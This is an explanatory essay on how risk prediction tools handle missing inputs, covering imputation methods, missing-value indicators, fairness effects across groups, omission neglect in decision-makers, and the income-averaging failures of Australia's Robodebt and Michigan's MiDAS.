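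Filling blanks with fixed values and adding missing indicators gave a c-index of up to 0.782, higher than simply filling in the median or most common category (0.776) or using regression imputation (0.768), which did well in the simulations. Adding indicators to a more elaborate imputation method raised the best figure slightly, to 0.783. Fixed values with indicators also took the least computing time to fill the blanks.

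These differences are small, but their direction makes sense. Hospital staff order tests when something worries them, so a missing result can mean that a patient seemed well. Regression imputation on its own replaces that information with a guess. The random splits also favoured indicators, because the test patients came from the same wards in the same two years as the patients used to build the model. Gao and colleagues warn that recording habits change, and report that after 2017 doctors at the hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs.

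Including the outcome in multiple imputation during development made no visible difference in Leuven, unlike in the simulations. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because the inputs predict infection only weakly, so knowing who became infected helps little in estimating the missing values. Sisk and colleagues had deliberately made their inputs strong predictors. The advice about the outcome therefore probably matters most for tools that predict well.

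Digitale and colleagues studied the records of 886 children who spent 1,220 periods on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. The records were divided into four-hour windows, and 18% of the values were missing. The team filled every gap to create a complete dataset, then deleted values in 15 ways, varying how many went missing and why. They repeated each deletion method 20 times, which gave 300 incomplete datasets for predicting whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later, and another 300 for predicting blood pressure four hours later.

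Last observation carried forward, which fills a blank with the patient's own most recent value, generally did best and was one of the simplest methods. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, did nearly as well on one measure of the ventilator outcome when the blanks were left unfilled. Accuracy depended more on what share of the values was missing than on why they were missing.

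Carrying forward had an advantage because the team had filled many of the original gaps in the dataset by drawing a straight line between a child's previous and next values, which made the record smoother than it really was. But it still produced some of the best estimates when they checked it on values that had actually been measured. The method suits intensive care, where staff measure most things every few hours and repeat a test if they expect a change. A cholesterol result from six years ago is a much weaker guide to a patient's cholesterol today, though it may still be better than the average for people of the same age.

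### When a better guess improves the prediction

If two inputs have a correlation of r, knowing one removes a fraction r² of the variance in the other. In Jonas's case the correlation is 0.4, so knowing his blood pressure removes only 16% of the variance in cholesterol. At a correlation of 0.1 it would remove 1%, and the best guess would be close to the average. In Albu and colleagues' simulated data with correlations of 0.1, no method noticeably beat mean imputation, and several sophisticated ones did worse because they picked up chance patterns.

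Even a much better estimate of a missing value may improve the final prediction only slightly, because that value is only one of many inputs. In the intensive care data, Digitale and colleagues measured the squared error of the filled-in values on a scale where mean imputation scores roughly 1. Carrying the last value forward cut that error by 0.41 on average. But models using this method predicted the two outcomes only 1.28% better on average than models using the other imputation methods.

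Some flexible models hardly need a good guess at all. Josse and colleagues proved that filling blanks with a constant, such as the average, can still lead to the best possible predictions if a flexible algorithm then learns from the filled-in data. Their proof covered one input with blanks, missing at random. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, extended it to any number of inputs and any reason for the blanks. The best possible prediction is

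E[Y | known inputs, which inputs are blank]

where Y is the outcome and E means the average among patients who match on everything after the bar. They proved that for almost every smooth rule for filling blanks, a sufficiently flexible algorithm gets as close to this as you like, given enough data.

On a chart with blood pressure on one axis and cholesterol on the other, patients with a measured cholesterol are scattered all over. Those without one all have C = 0, so they lie on a single straight line, and if the measurements are precise enough, almost nobody else is exactly on it. The algorithm can therefore learn one rule for the line, such as −2.2 + 0.7B, and a different rule for everywhere else. Regression imputation would put the untested patients on a sloping line, which is just as easy to separate. The accuracy of the guess doesn't matter in the end, because the filled-in value serves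 to mark which patients were untested.

The theorem has two practical limits. Real measurements are rounded, so if the fill-in value is also a common result, some tested patients land on the line with the untested ones. More importantly, the theorem applies to unlimited data. Jonas's risk on the line is 31%, while a man with the same blood pressure and a measured cholesterol just above average has a risk of about 18%. The algorithm has to learn this jump, and with ten inputs there could be jumps between as many as 1,024 groups. In simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, a neural network that learned to fill blanks and predict at the same time gave the best results.

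The intensive care study fits this account. Mean imputation filled in the least accurate values of any method, but when boosted trees predicted the ventilator outcome, it did nearly as well as the best method. It did less well with a linear model, which can't adjust its prediction separately for patients whose value is exactly the average.

### Why this doesn't rescue a fixed formula

The theorem applies to an algorithm trained on data with the averages already filled in, so it does not show that averages are harmless in a tool like QRISK3. QRISK3's developers filled their blanks with varied, plausible values, so the formula could not learn a separate rule for patients at the average. It scores Jonas as if his cholesterol had been measured and found to be average.

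A better guess helps a fixed formula but doesn't make it optimal. Le Morvan and colleagues considered the ideal case, a perfect formula for complete records combined with the best possible estimate of each missing value. The result is generally still not the best prediction, because a curved formula's result at the average input usually differs from its average result. If one input is missing, the shortfall lies between

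½ × h₁ × v and ½ × h₂ × v

where v is the variance that remains in the missing input once the others are known, and h₁ and h₂ are the smallest and largest curvature of the formula. It is small if the formula is nearly straight or if the known inputs almost determine the missing one.

For Jonas, if being untested carries no information, this shortfall is about one percentage point, the difference between 25% and 26%. Using the average instead of the regression estimate widens it by another seven points. The quality of the guess therefore matters a good deal for a formula that nobody will retrain, though it hardly matters for a flexible algorithm with plenty of data. The owner of such a formula could replace its age-and-sex averages with regression equations that use everything on record, without changing any weights.

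Neither change would capture the extra risk of untested patients, which raises Jonas's risk to 31% in the example. Capturing it requires outcome data from people with the same blank. About 60% of the 7.89 million patients in the data behind QRISK3 had no cholesterol ratio, so its developers could have estimated a separate formula from more than four million people missing the same value as Jonas. That formula would stay accurate only as long as GP surgeries kept testing the same kinds of patients.

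## What if the absence itself carries information, and whom does averaging misjudge?

Jonas, the invented patient with no cholesterol result, had a risk of 31% under the submodel because untested patients in the example's records fell ill more often than expected from their other inputs. In real records, untested people are often healthier, because doctors mostly test patients they are worried about. Filling every blank with an average ignores both patterns. If one group has many more blanks than another, averaging also produces more errors in that group, even when the blanks carry no information.

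### Why a blank can point either way

*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated healthy. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* cites a study of common laboratory tests in which the time of the request often predicted death within three years better than the result did. General practitioners also do fewer routine investigations on people who seem healthy, according to *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis*. Similarly, someone requests the Canadian psychological assessments only when worried about a person, so a missing assessment may mean that nobody was worried.

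Missing values that point to high risk often result from the person's own behavior or circumstances. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* notes that heavy drinkers are more likely to skip questions about alcohol. Patients on low incomes may go without expensive tests, however ill they are.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, trace unequal gaps in medical records to three causes. First, some groups have poor access to care. Second, some fall outside guidelines that researchers wrote with other patients in mind. For example, women with heart failure more often report fatigue and men more often report chest pain, so fewer women will get a heart scan under a guideline based on chest pain. Third, doctors test when they suspect a problem, and their suspicion depends on what they expect of a given group. In the first two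 cases, the values are missing at random if the record includes the person's group and symptoms. In the third, they are missing not at random, because the doctor's decision to test depends on the likely result itself.

English primary care records show that a missing value can itself carry information about heart risk. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* followed 1.85 million adults, of whom 69,870 developed cardiovascular disease. The team used multiple imputation to fill gaps in smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol ratio and body mass index, then compared people with imputed values to people with measured ones. The two groups developed the disease at different rates even after adjustment for other risk factors, which would not be expected if the recorded data explained the gaps. The team found the difference unsurprising, since healthy people visit their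 practice less.

Other figures from the same study fit that explanation. People with no recorded ethnicity had less than half the comparison group's rate of cardiovascular disease (a relative rate of 0.46 in women and 0.42 in men), although this may be partly because falling ill gives staff a reason to record ethnicity. QRISK2 does not include how often a patient attends. Compared with the team's own model, which included attendance, QRISK2 overestimated ten-year risk by an average of 1.6 percentage points for people with no entries in their record over the previous year, and underestimated it by an average of 1.9 points for those with 50 or more.

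### Equal risk, four times the blanks

Suppose two districts, Eastfield and Westfield, each have 1,000 patients. In each district, 500 people have a risk of 4% when all inputs are known and 500 have a risk of 20%, so the average is 12% and 120 people will fall ill. Only a blood test can distinguish the two groups. In Eastfield, 10% of patients have not had the test. In Westfield, where the clinic is far away, 40% have not. Within each district, patients miss the test at random. The calculator gives everyone without a result the pooled average of 12%, and doctors treat people who score 15% or more.

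A false alarm is someone above the threshold who would not have fallen ill, and a missed case is someone below it who does.

| | No test result | Above 15% | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either district, if everyone had the test | 0 | 500 | 400 | 20 |
| Eastfield | 100 | 450 | 360 | 30 |
| Westfield | 400 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Doctors miss a quarter of the cases in Eastfield and half of those in Westfield. Westfield has fewer false alarms, but only because nobody with a missing input can reach the threshold.

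With a threshold of 10%, the pattern of errors reverses, because everyone with a missing input now scores above the threshold. Westfield has 592 false alarms to Eastfield's 448, and 12 missed cases to Eastfield's 18. Whether that is better for Westfield depends on what a high score leads to. Westfield does rather well if it leads to a cheap and harmless drug, but if these were defendants and a high score led to detention, Westfield would have 144 more people locked up needlessly than Eastfield.

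A routine check of the tool would probably not reveal the problem. In both districts, 12% of the people who score 12% fall ill, so the score is perfectly calibrated in each. The c-index is 0.69 in Eastfield and 0.66 in Westfield, a difference that looks minor even though the tool misses twice as many cases in one district as in the other. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) adjusts hospital predictions separately for patients with different gaps in their data, and warns that calibrating predictions for people with the same kind of gap does not make them fair to demographic groups.

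### Would separate averages help?

An obvious remedy is to give each group its own average. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, worked out when a single pooled value treats two groups differently. They measured the average squared error of the filled-in values in each group, and showed that the gap between the groups is

|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + (v₀ − v₁)|

where p is each group's share of all the blanks, m is its average and v its variance. The formula assumes that blanks are random within each group and that the tool uses the best possible constant.

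The formula gives zero for the two districts because their averages and variances are equal. Yet Westfield has twice as many missed cases because it has more blanks, and the formula measures only the error per blank. A method can therefore appear fair in how accurately it fills gaps and still lead to very uneven decisions.

If the groups' averages do differ, the pooled value will suit one group better than the other. A working tool can average only the values on record, of which 900 come from Eastfield and 600 from Westfield. If the districts' averages were one unit apart, the pooled value would be off by 0.4 for Eastfield's untested patients and by 0.6 for Westfield's. Jeong and colleagues suggest filling each group's gaps separately in such cases, where that is legal and ethical.

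But Jeanselme and colleagues prove that separate averages can hurt the very group they are meant to help. If a tool fills a group's blanks with the value f, the average squared error is

(f − μ)² + v

where μ is the true average of the group's missing values and v is their variance. Suppose doctors in one group weigh mainly patients who look too thin. The recorded weights in that group average 55 kg, while the patients nobody weighed average 74 kg. If the pooled average across all groups is 70 kg, it is off by 4 kg, and the group's own average is off by 19. The records alone can't settle which average is closer, because μ is the average of values that nobody wrote down.

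In simulations and in MIMIC-III, a widely used database of hospital records, Jeanselme and colleagues found no method of filling in missing values that consistently narrowed the gaps between groups. Methods with similar overall accuracy could favour opposite groups. So a developer who compares methods only on overall accuracy may unknowingly choose which group bears more of the errors.

### What the fairness experiments show

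Most experiments on this question reuse a few public datasets. COMPAS records whether police rearrested Florida defendants within two years. Adult comes from the 1994 US census and records whether people earned more than $50,000. HSLS follows more than 23,000 American high school students, and the models predict their mathematics scores. Researchers compare groups on the false-negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, or on the false-positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it flags.

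HSLS is the most realistic dataset here because its missing values are real. The education of the student's second caregiver is missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from underrepresented minorities. Jeong and colleagues attribute the gap to a larger share of single-parent families in the second group. For some of these students, imputation therefore fills in an education level for a second caregiver they don't have.

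Jeong and colleagues trained decision trees that accept blanks, with a penalty for unequal error rates, and compared them with existing fairness methods applied after imputation. On COMPAS, their trees were more accurate than every rival at the same gap in false negatives. On Adult, they tied with one rival. On HSLS, they were more accurate when a larger gap was allowed, but a rival got the gap closer to zero. The results also depended heavily on how imputation and fairness methods were paired, and the team proved that no imputation method is right for every kind of model. However, they created the blanks in COMPAS and Adult themselves, at rates chosen to produce a clear disparity, so the size of the benefit on those datasets is little evidence of the benefit on real records.

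*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* examined whether a model should be given indicators showing which values are missing. In the COMPAS and Adult datasets, the indicators made little difference when values were missing at random or for reasons that depended only on recorded data. When the missingness depended on unrecorded information, they clearly improved results, mostly in accuracy. In the HSLS dataset, the gains varied with the fairness method, and one of the more elaborate ways of using information about missing values raised accuracy but reduced fairness.

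The same paper proves that, under a fairness constraint, imputation can limit accuracy in a way that neither more data nor better guesses can fix. This is compatible with the theorem of Le Morvan and colleagues, which relies on measurements precise enough for an algorithm to tell which values were filled in. The new proof uses an input with only a few categories, where a blank filled in as "no" looks like every other "no". Many items in criminal justice and credit tools also have only a few categories.

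*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* removed values from half of the records in COMPAS, Adult and a German credit dataset, then compared ways of handling the gaps. Models were fairest on average when the incomplete records were deleted, and least fair when the gaps were filled with the most common value or with values from similar people. The reason the values were missing had little effect. But everyone in the test sets had complete data, so the results apply to building a model from incomplete records. A patient or defendant with missing data still needs a score, and deleting their record can't provide one.

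Their finding about the reason for the blanks also conflicts with earlier work by Zhang and Long, which the same paper summarises. Zhang and Long tried seven imputation methods on one dataset and found that the fairness of the predictions did depend on why values were missing. All seven methods filled gaps less accurately for some groups than others, and this disparity grew as more data went missing. According to *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), Zhang and Long have also derived limits on how wrong an estimate of fairness can be when data are missing.

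*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) reported that models learned from incomplete rows were less biased, and later work by the same researchers found smaller gaps between groups among people with missing data. These results call for caution because, as *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* points out, people with missing data may do worse in every group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another get a favourable result, the gap is 20 points. If the figures are 6% and 4%, the gap is only two points, but the outcome is no fairer to the people in either group.

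### Thin credit files

The best evidence from a tool in real use comes from American credit scores. Someone with few loans or a short credit history has what lenders call a thin file. Like a blank on a form, a thin file leaves less information for telling a good borrower from a bad one, though it isn't quite the same, since the score is designed to work with whatever is there.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million consumers to test VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, on mortgage applicants. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so they looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income. For comparison, Westfield's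 AUC is about 4% lower than Eastfield's.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight helped much. Differences in what the files contained, including how sparse they were and whether they showed past defaults, explained roughly half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on file, and may reflect missed payments that lenders never reported or default that is inherently harder to predict. Thin files are therefore one cause among several, and the study doesn't isolate how much of the gap they explain.

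Using a model of how lenders decide, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the extra approvals would go to people whose rejection had been inefficient. That estimate rests on more assumptions than the AUC figures, and they had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses. Still, the two approaches gave similar gaps in accuracy.

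Thin credit files also tend to stay thin, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. After a refusal, the next lender has just as little information. A missing cholesterol value, by contrast, doesn't prevent the patient from having the test later.

### Should a model treat absence as a predictor?

If blanks carry information, a model can use it, for instance through a missing indicator, a variable that marks whether a value is absent. Researchers disagree about whether it should. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) states that taking the pattern of blanks into account can make a prediction more accurate because it adds information, but that the pattern may change between the model's development and its use, and the resulting distortion can cancel the gain.

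*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* illustrates this with a simulation of 20,000 patients, each with two characteristics that affected the outcome. Doctors never recorded the first, and recorded the second for about half of the patients, mostly those at higher risk. A model that included an indicator for whether the second was missing had a c-index of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model built and tested with the second recorded for every patient. The model with the indicator did better because the doctors' decision to measure the second characteristic carried information about the first.

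The same model was then applied to new patients whose blanks were now random. Its c-index fell to 0.541, barely better than chance. When every new patient had a measurement, the model ranked them as well as the complete-data model did, but its predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average. During development, having a measurement had been a sign that a doctor was worried, which was no longer true for the new patients. Multiple imputation performed much better in these tests, but it used the outcome to fill in the blanks, which no tool can do in practice.

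Recording practice also changes a great deal outside simulations. In the English primary care data, the share of people with no smoking status recorded fell from 47.3% in 1998 to 14.3% in 2010, and the share with no cholesterol ratio fell from 97.8% to 72.2%. Over that period, practices had gained electronic links to laboratories and payments for recording risk factors. Someone without a smoking record in 2010 was probably a different sort of patient from someone without one in 1998. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in what staff record about patients when the patients themselves stay the same.

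Leaving out the indicator doesn't remove this danger. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while official figures put the region's true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the others had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere. A new question about vaccination on the intake form would have abruptly changed the data, even with the same patients.

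Zhou and colleagues show how badly a model can perform after such a change when nothing marks the blanks. Suppose inputs A and B carry the same information, and one hospital almost always records B while another almost always records A. A model built at the first hospital relies on B. At the second hospital B is nearly always zero, so the model does no better than giving every patient the average. If an indicator marks what is missing, the best prediction for a given record stays the same in both hospitals, provided the blanks are random or depend only on fully recorded inputs. This protection does not extend to cases where a missing value carries new information about the patient, which is where the indicator is most useful.

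The objection about access is harder to answer with better engineering. Suppose 300 untested people were healthy and didn't need the test, and 6% of them fall ill, while another 200 couldn't get an appointment, and 18% of them fall ill. That makes 54 cases among 500 people, so a model with a single indicator for a missing test assigns them all a risk of 10.8%. If treatment requires a risk of at least 15%, none of the 200 gets it, and their lack of access has counted as a mildly reassuring sign. In court, the same arithmetic could count against a defendant who declined an interview for reasons that had nothing to do with risk.

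A model can also give people a reason to withhold information. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* warns that someone may leave an answer blank if the true answer would score worse, although its experiments did not test this. If enough people did so, a larger share of the blanks would come from high-risk people, and the weight the model gives to the missing-value indicator would be out of date.

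Much of the same criticism applies to averages. QRISK3 counts a smoker who leaves the smoking question blank as a non-smoker, which gives them a lower risk score than any indicator estimated from real outcomes would. Mean imputation also assigns the 200 people without appointments a value unrelated to their circumstances. Ignoring absence also affects groups differently, as Westfield's missed cases show. The case against indicators is strongest when the alternative is to find out the real answer, and weaker when it is to assume an average one.

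Whether a score should use a blank as information depends largely on who leaves it and whether they know how the score works. In Leuven, hospital staff decided which tests to order, and Gao and colleagues obtained a small gain in accuracy by adding indicators for missing values. A hospital can reasonably use these indicators if it runs the model inside its own software, where doctors don't see the inputs, and re-estimates it regularly. The English recording figures and the incentive to withhold answers are both reasons not to rely on blanks in a national calculator that stays in use for years, or in a form on which the person being scored decides what to answer.

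## What does the decision-maker see, and are gaps noticed?

A doctor who knows that an input is blank can order the missing test, or be more cautious about a score just below the threshold. Whether she knows depends partly on what the software displays and saves. It also depends on whether she notices missing information that nobody points out, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

### From the calculator to the notes

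Many British general practices keep their records in a program called EMIS Web. Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS* describes an add-on that calculates QRISK3 inside it. When the add-on finds a condition in the patient's record, it displays a message that the calculation will include it. If no message appears, the clinician has to tick a box for the condition to count. The form also shows the date staff last recorded each item, but Primary Care IT warns clinicians not to rely on these dates to check for gaps, because the calculation may leave out an item that has a date or include one that doesn't.

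The add-on has two "Calculate" buttons, which differ in how they treat the variability of systolic blood pressure. One enters zero, as if all the patient's readings had been identical. This is the most favourable value, because any variation raises the risk. The other button estimates the variability from the patient's readings over the past five years and always gives a higher score. According to Primary Care IT, users of the online calculator commonly leave the box blank, which gives the same result as entering zero. Pate and colleagues, however, filled this input with an average when they imitated the working calculator.

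A clinician who uses the estimate sees a short explanation of it on screen. EMIS does not save the explanation to the notes, so Primary Care IT suggests copying and pasting it. The company also warns that pressing both buttons may cause confusion in the records. A patient could have two QRISK3 scores from the same morning, say 9.6% and 10.3%, on either side of the treatment threshold, and a colleague reading the notes a year later might not know why they differed.

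Full Health Medical's *QRISK3®* describes software that puts the score into a health report. Users must enter a cholesterol ratio, but the software uses estimated data if they leave out blood pressure or body mass index. The report shows a coloured flag: green for a risk below 10%, amber for 10–20%, red for anything higher, and blue for people who can't have a score, such as those who have already had a heart attack. None of the four colours shows that a score used estimated data, so a man with no blood pressure reading can get the same green flag as a man with every measurement.

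The public QRISK website describes its result as the average risk of people with the same risk factors as those entered. That description is accurate only if the form is complete.

Courts and probation services often receive details along with the number, such as the PSA's list of factors or a SARA-V2 assessor's written account of the gaps. But anyone who passes on only the result omits these details. A STABLE-2007 risk band on its own, for example, doesn't show that four of the 13 items were blank.

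### People overlook what nobody mentions

Consumer psychologists call the failure to notice that relevant information is missing "omission neglect". In a 1992 experiment, people read either a few or many good points about a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras liked it about equally in both cases, and were about equally confident. People given only a few points judged the camera more moderately only when something made them aware of what was missing.

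Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) looked for the reason in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*. They gave 171 students four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features that matter most when judging any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. People seem to infer what matters partly from what they happen to have been told. The students who knew most about bicycles showed no clear difference, but there were only 18 of them.

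In another of their experiments, 98 business students read three good points about a car and then divided 100% among car features according to how much each mattered. Some had a list of those three features plus "all other attributes", and gave the three a total of 80.8%. Others had a list of nine features, including those three, plus "all other attributes", and gave the three only 34.7%. On a scale from −4 to +4, students with the short list rated the car at 1.65, and those with the long list rated it at 0.31. Naming the missing features lowered the rating, although neither group had read anything bad about the car.

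Comparison also helped people notice gaps. When 83 students rated a car described by its price and three good features, the average rating was 1.29 if they saw that car alone and 0.66 if they also saw a second car described by six other features. But their confidence did not fall significantly.

These results apply only partly to risk scores. The students weighed the features themselves, whereas a formula weighs the inputs before a doctor sees the score. The doctor therefore can't give too much weight to the known inputs, as the students did with the known features, but she may well be as confident in a score from seven inputs as in one from ten. Her expertise would help if she saw a list of inputs with cholesterol missing, because she knows that cholesterol matters, but she can't use that knowledge if she sees only "8%".

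Training may also wear off. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023), students could choose between two air conditioners or put off the choice to collect more information. The descriptions covered none of the eight features that matter in an air conditioner. One group decided straight after reading a guide to those features, another decided a week after reading it, and a third never saw the guide.

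| | Straight after the guide | A week later | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61 | 47 | 61 |
| Weight given to features not described | 20.2% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 9) | 5.18 | 6.87 | 5.80 |
| Put off the choice | 49.2% | 29.8% | 45.9% |

After a week, the students were no better at noticing missing features than those who had never read the guide, but they were more confident. An experiment with 114 students and cable television plans gave similar results for the delay. In the delayed groups, 48% of students in the air conditioner experiment and 57% in the cable television experiment never came back, and those who did may have been unusual. Still, a probation officer who learned a tool's items on a course two years ago could similarly have forgotten some of them while still feeling that she knows the tool.

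### Charts that mark the filled-in values

*Visualization of missing data* (2024) reports that one of the first user studies in the field found that people may not notice missing data in a chart when a default value takes its place.

In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) showed people line graphs of tweets per minute over an hour and asked which half-hour had the higher average. They deleted up to 30% of the 60 points, filled the gaps in three ways and drew the filled-in points in several styles. One style left the gaps visible. Others coloured the filled-in points, drew them hollow or added error bars, which show a range of likely values.

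The 64 people whose answers counted gave graphs with visible gaps the lowest rating for data quality, 3.60 out of 7. They gave 4.53 to graphs with error bars on a connected line and 4.3 to those with coloured points and lines. Their accuracy in answering questions was about the same with every style, but the way the researchers had filled the gaps did affect it. Accuracy was 81% when a straight line joined the neighbouring points, 77% when the average filled the gaps and 71% when zeros did.

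Marking an imputed value doesn't necessarily make readers more cautious. In this study, the data looked better to people with marked values than with gaps, perhaps because the graph looked complete and someone had evidently dealt with the problem. The study can't show whether people would have noticed an unmarked imputed value, because a tutorial had told them all that the researchers had "guessed" some values, and every graph style either marked the guesses or left them out.

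In a later study, *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked 202 people to estimate averages and trends from scatterplots in which 30% or 50% of the observations had a missing value. Some people saw only the complete points. Others also saw the points with imputed values, either as single dots or with a display of uncertainty, such as a 95% interval. The table shows the estimated chance that a typical person would rate their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 when estimating an average.

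| What people saw | Chance of confidence of 3 or more |
|---|---|
| Complete points only | 64% |
| Imputed values as single dots | 52% |
| Imputed values with 95% intervals | 31% |

People who saw only the complete points were the most confident and had the largest systematic error. Those who saw intervals were the least confident, and their estimates had almost no systematic error, though they varied more from person to person. When people estimated a trend instead, their confidence was about the same with single dots (67%) as with complete points only (66%), and intervals did not reliably improve the estimates.

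*Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021) also found an advantage in showing imputed values with error bars. People who saw the bars thought more about data quality and made decisions more consistently than people who saw only a count of the missing values.

An unmarked imputed value is probably even harder to detect in a risk score than in a chart, because a score is a single number, while a chart has dozens of points and an odd one can stand out. The results on confidence may apply better to risk scores. They suggest that showing a substitute value without a range lowers a reader's confidence a little or not at all, while showing a range lowers it considerably.

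### What clinicians say about averages

*Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at French trauma centres, where doctors often have to act before laboratory results arrive. Of the 55 people who responded, 20 finished the survey. It presented a patient who might be in shock from blood loss, with one value missing, and three simple models that predicted the risk: a points score, a regression formula and a decision tree.

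The team then told the clinicians the average haemoglobin level of the patients in the dataset. Almost all of the 23 who answered said it neither changed nor helped their decision. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." Another wanted any imputed value clearly marked, ideally with its uncertainty, so that doctors could compare the predictions with and without it. When a value was missing from a score they already used, some clinicians assumed the worst case, some estimated the value from the patient's history, and some did without the score.

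The doctors' answers were not entirely consistent. When the team asked them to choose between methods, mean imputation was among the most popular for the points score and the decision tree, and 15 of the 23 said they almost trusted the points score for this diagnosis. The survey was also small, and doctors with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

More importantly, the clinicians knew a value was missing because the researchers had told them. A doctor who would reject an average if she saw it can still act on one hidden inside a score. None of these experiments gave professionals a finished risk score calculated from partly imputed inputs and tested whether they asked if any inputs were missing. The existing evidence makes it likely that most wouldn't, but that experiment would be easy to run and would answer the question better than any study of cameras or tweets.

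### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts rather than risk scores, but it used averages in place of missing records on a very large scale, and later inquiries established what the people involved had been told.

Many Australian welfare payments fall as the recipient's income rises. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, recipients report their income every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depends on it. The scheme checked these reports against tax records, which gave each person's earnings for a whole year. The missing input was the person's earnings in each fortnight.

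The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's annual earnings by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, the agency treated the average as their income and demanded repayment.

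Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then studies on a student benefit for the second half. While on the benefit, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Her annual total of $26,000 is correct in both rows, but averaging moves half of it into months when she had no job. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $400 a fortnight. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by $300, so for the 13 fortnights when she had no job, the system calculates a debt of 13 × $300, or $3,900, although she owes nothing.

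Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for half a year before going back to study. She told the later inquiry that "it was really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year", according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Her test case in the Federal Court led the government to concede in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

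Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to look at a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, according to the inquiry's account, reproduced on the blog Barnoldlaw (2023). They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay information. Robodebt used an average instead of obtaining the missing record. It was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from just three tax years, according to another passage of the same account, on Self-Employed Australia's website. Checking them at the old rate would have taken more than 40 years.

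The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt found that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee for approval in March 2015 did not mention averaging either. The proposal also left out advice from the department responsible for welfare policy that the planned use of averaging was unlawful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme. His report criticised its usability and transparency but concluded that it was operating consistently with the law (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017). The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct,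 and cleared four other people.

The Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the scheme often produced inaccurate results, did not follow the legal rules for calculating income, and caused suffering to recipients and their families. By then, the government had cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

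Amato could recognise the error because she knew when she had worked, and payslips could prove it. A patient whose risk score uses an average cholesterol value doesn't know his own cholesterol, and neither having a heart attack nor avoiding one would show that 8% was the wrong figure for him. Recipients complained about Robodebt within about a year and a half of its launch. A similar flaw in a risk score would produce far fewer complaints, because almost nobody could notice it.

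### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, it decided some cases by itself and referred others to staff. It produced findings of fraud, with penalties, and like Robodebt, it was not a risk score.

Michigan employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed unemployment benefits weekly. The agency averaged the wages over the quarter. Suppose a man earns $800 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His $4,800 in wages, spread over 13 weeks, comes to $369 a week. The records then appear to show that he worked throughout his claim and hid it.

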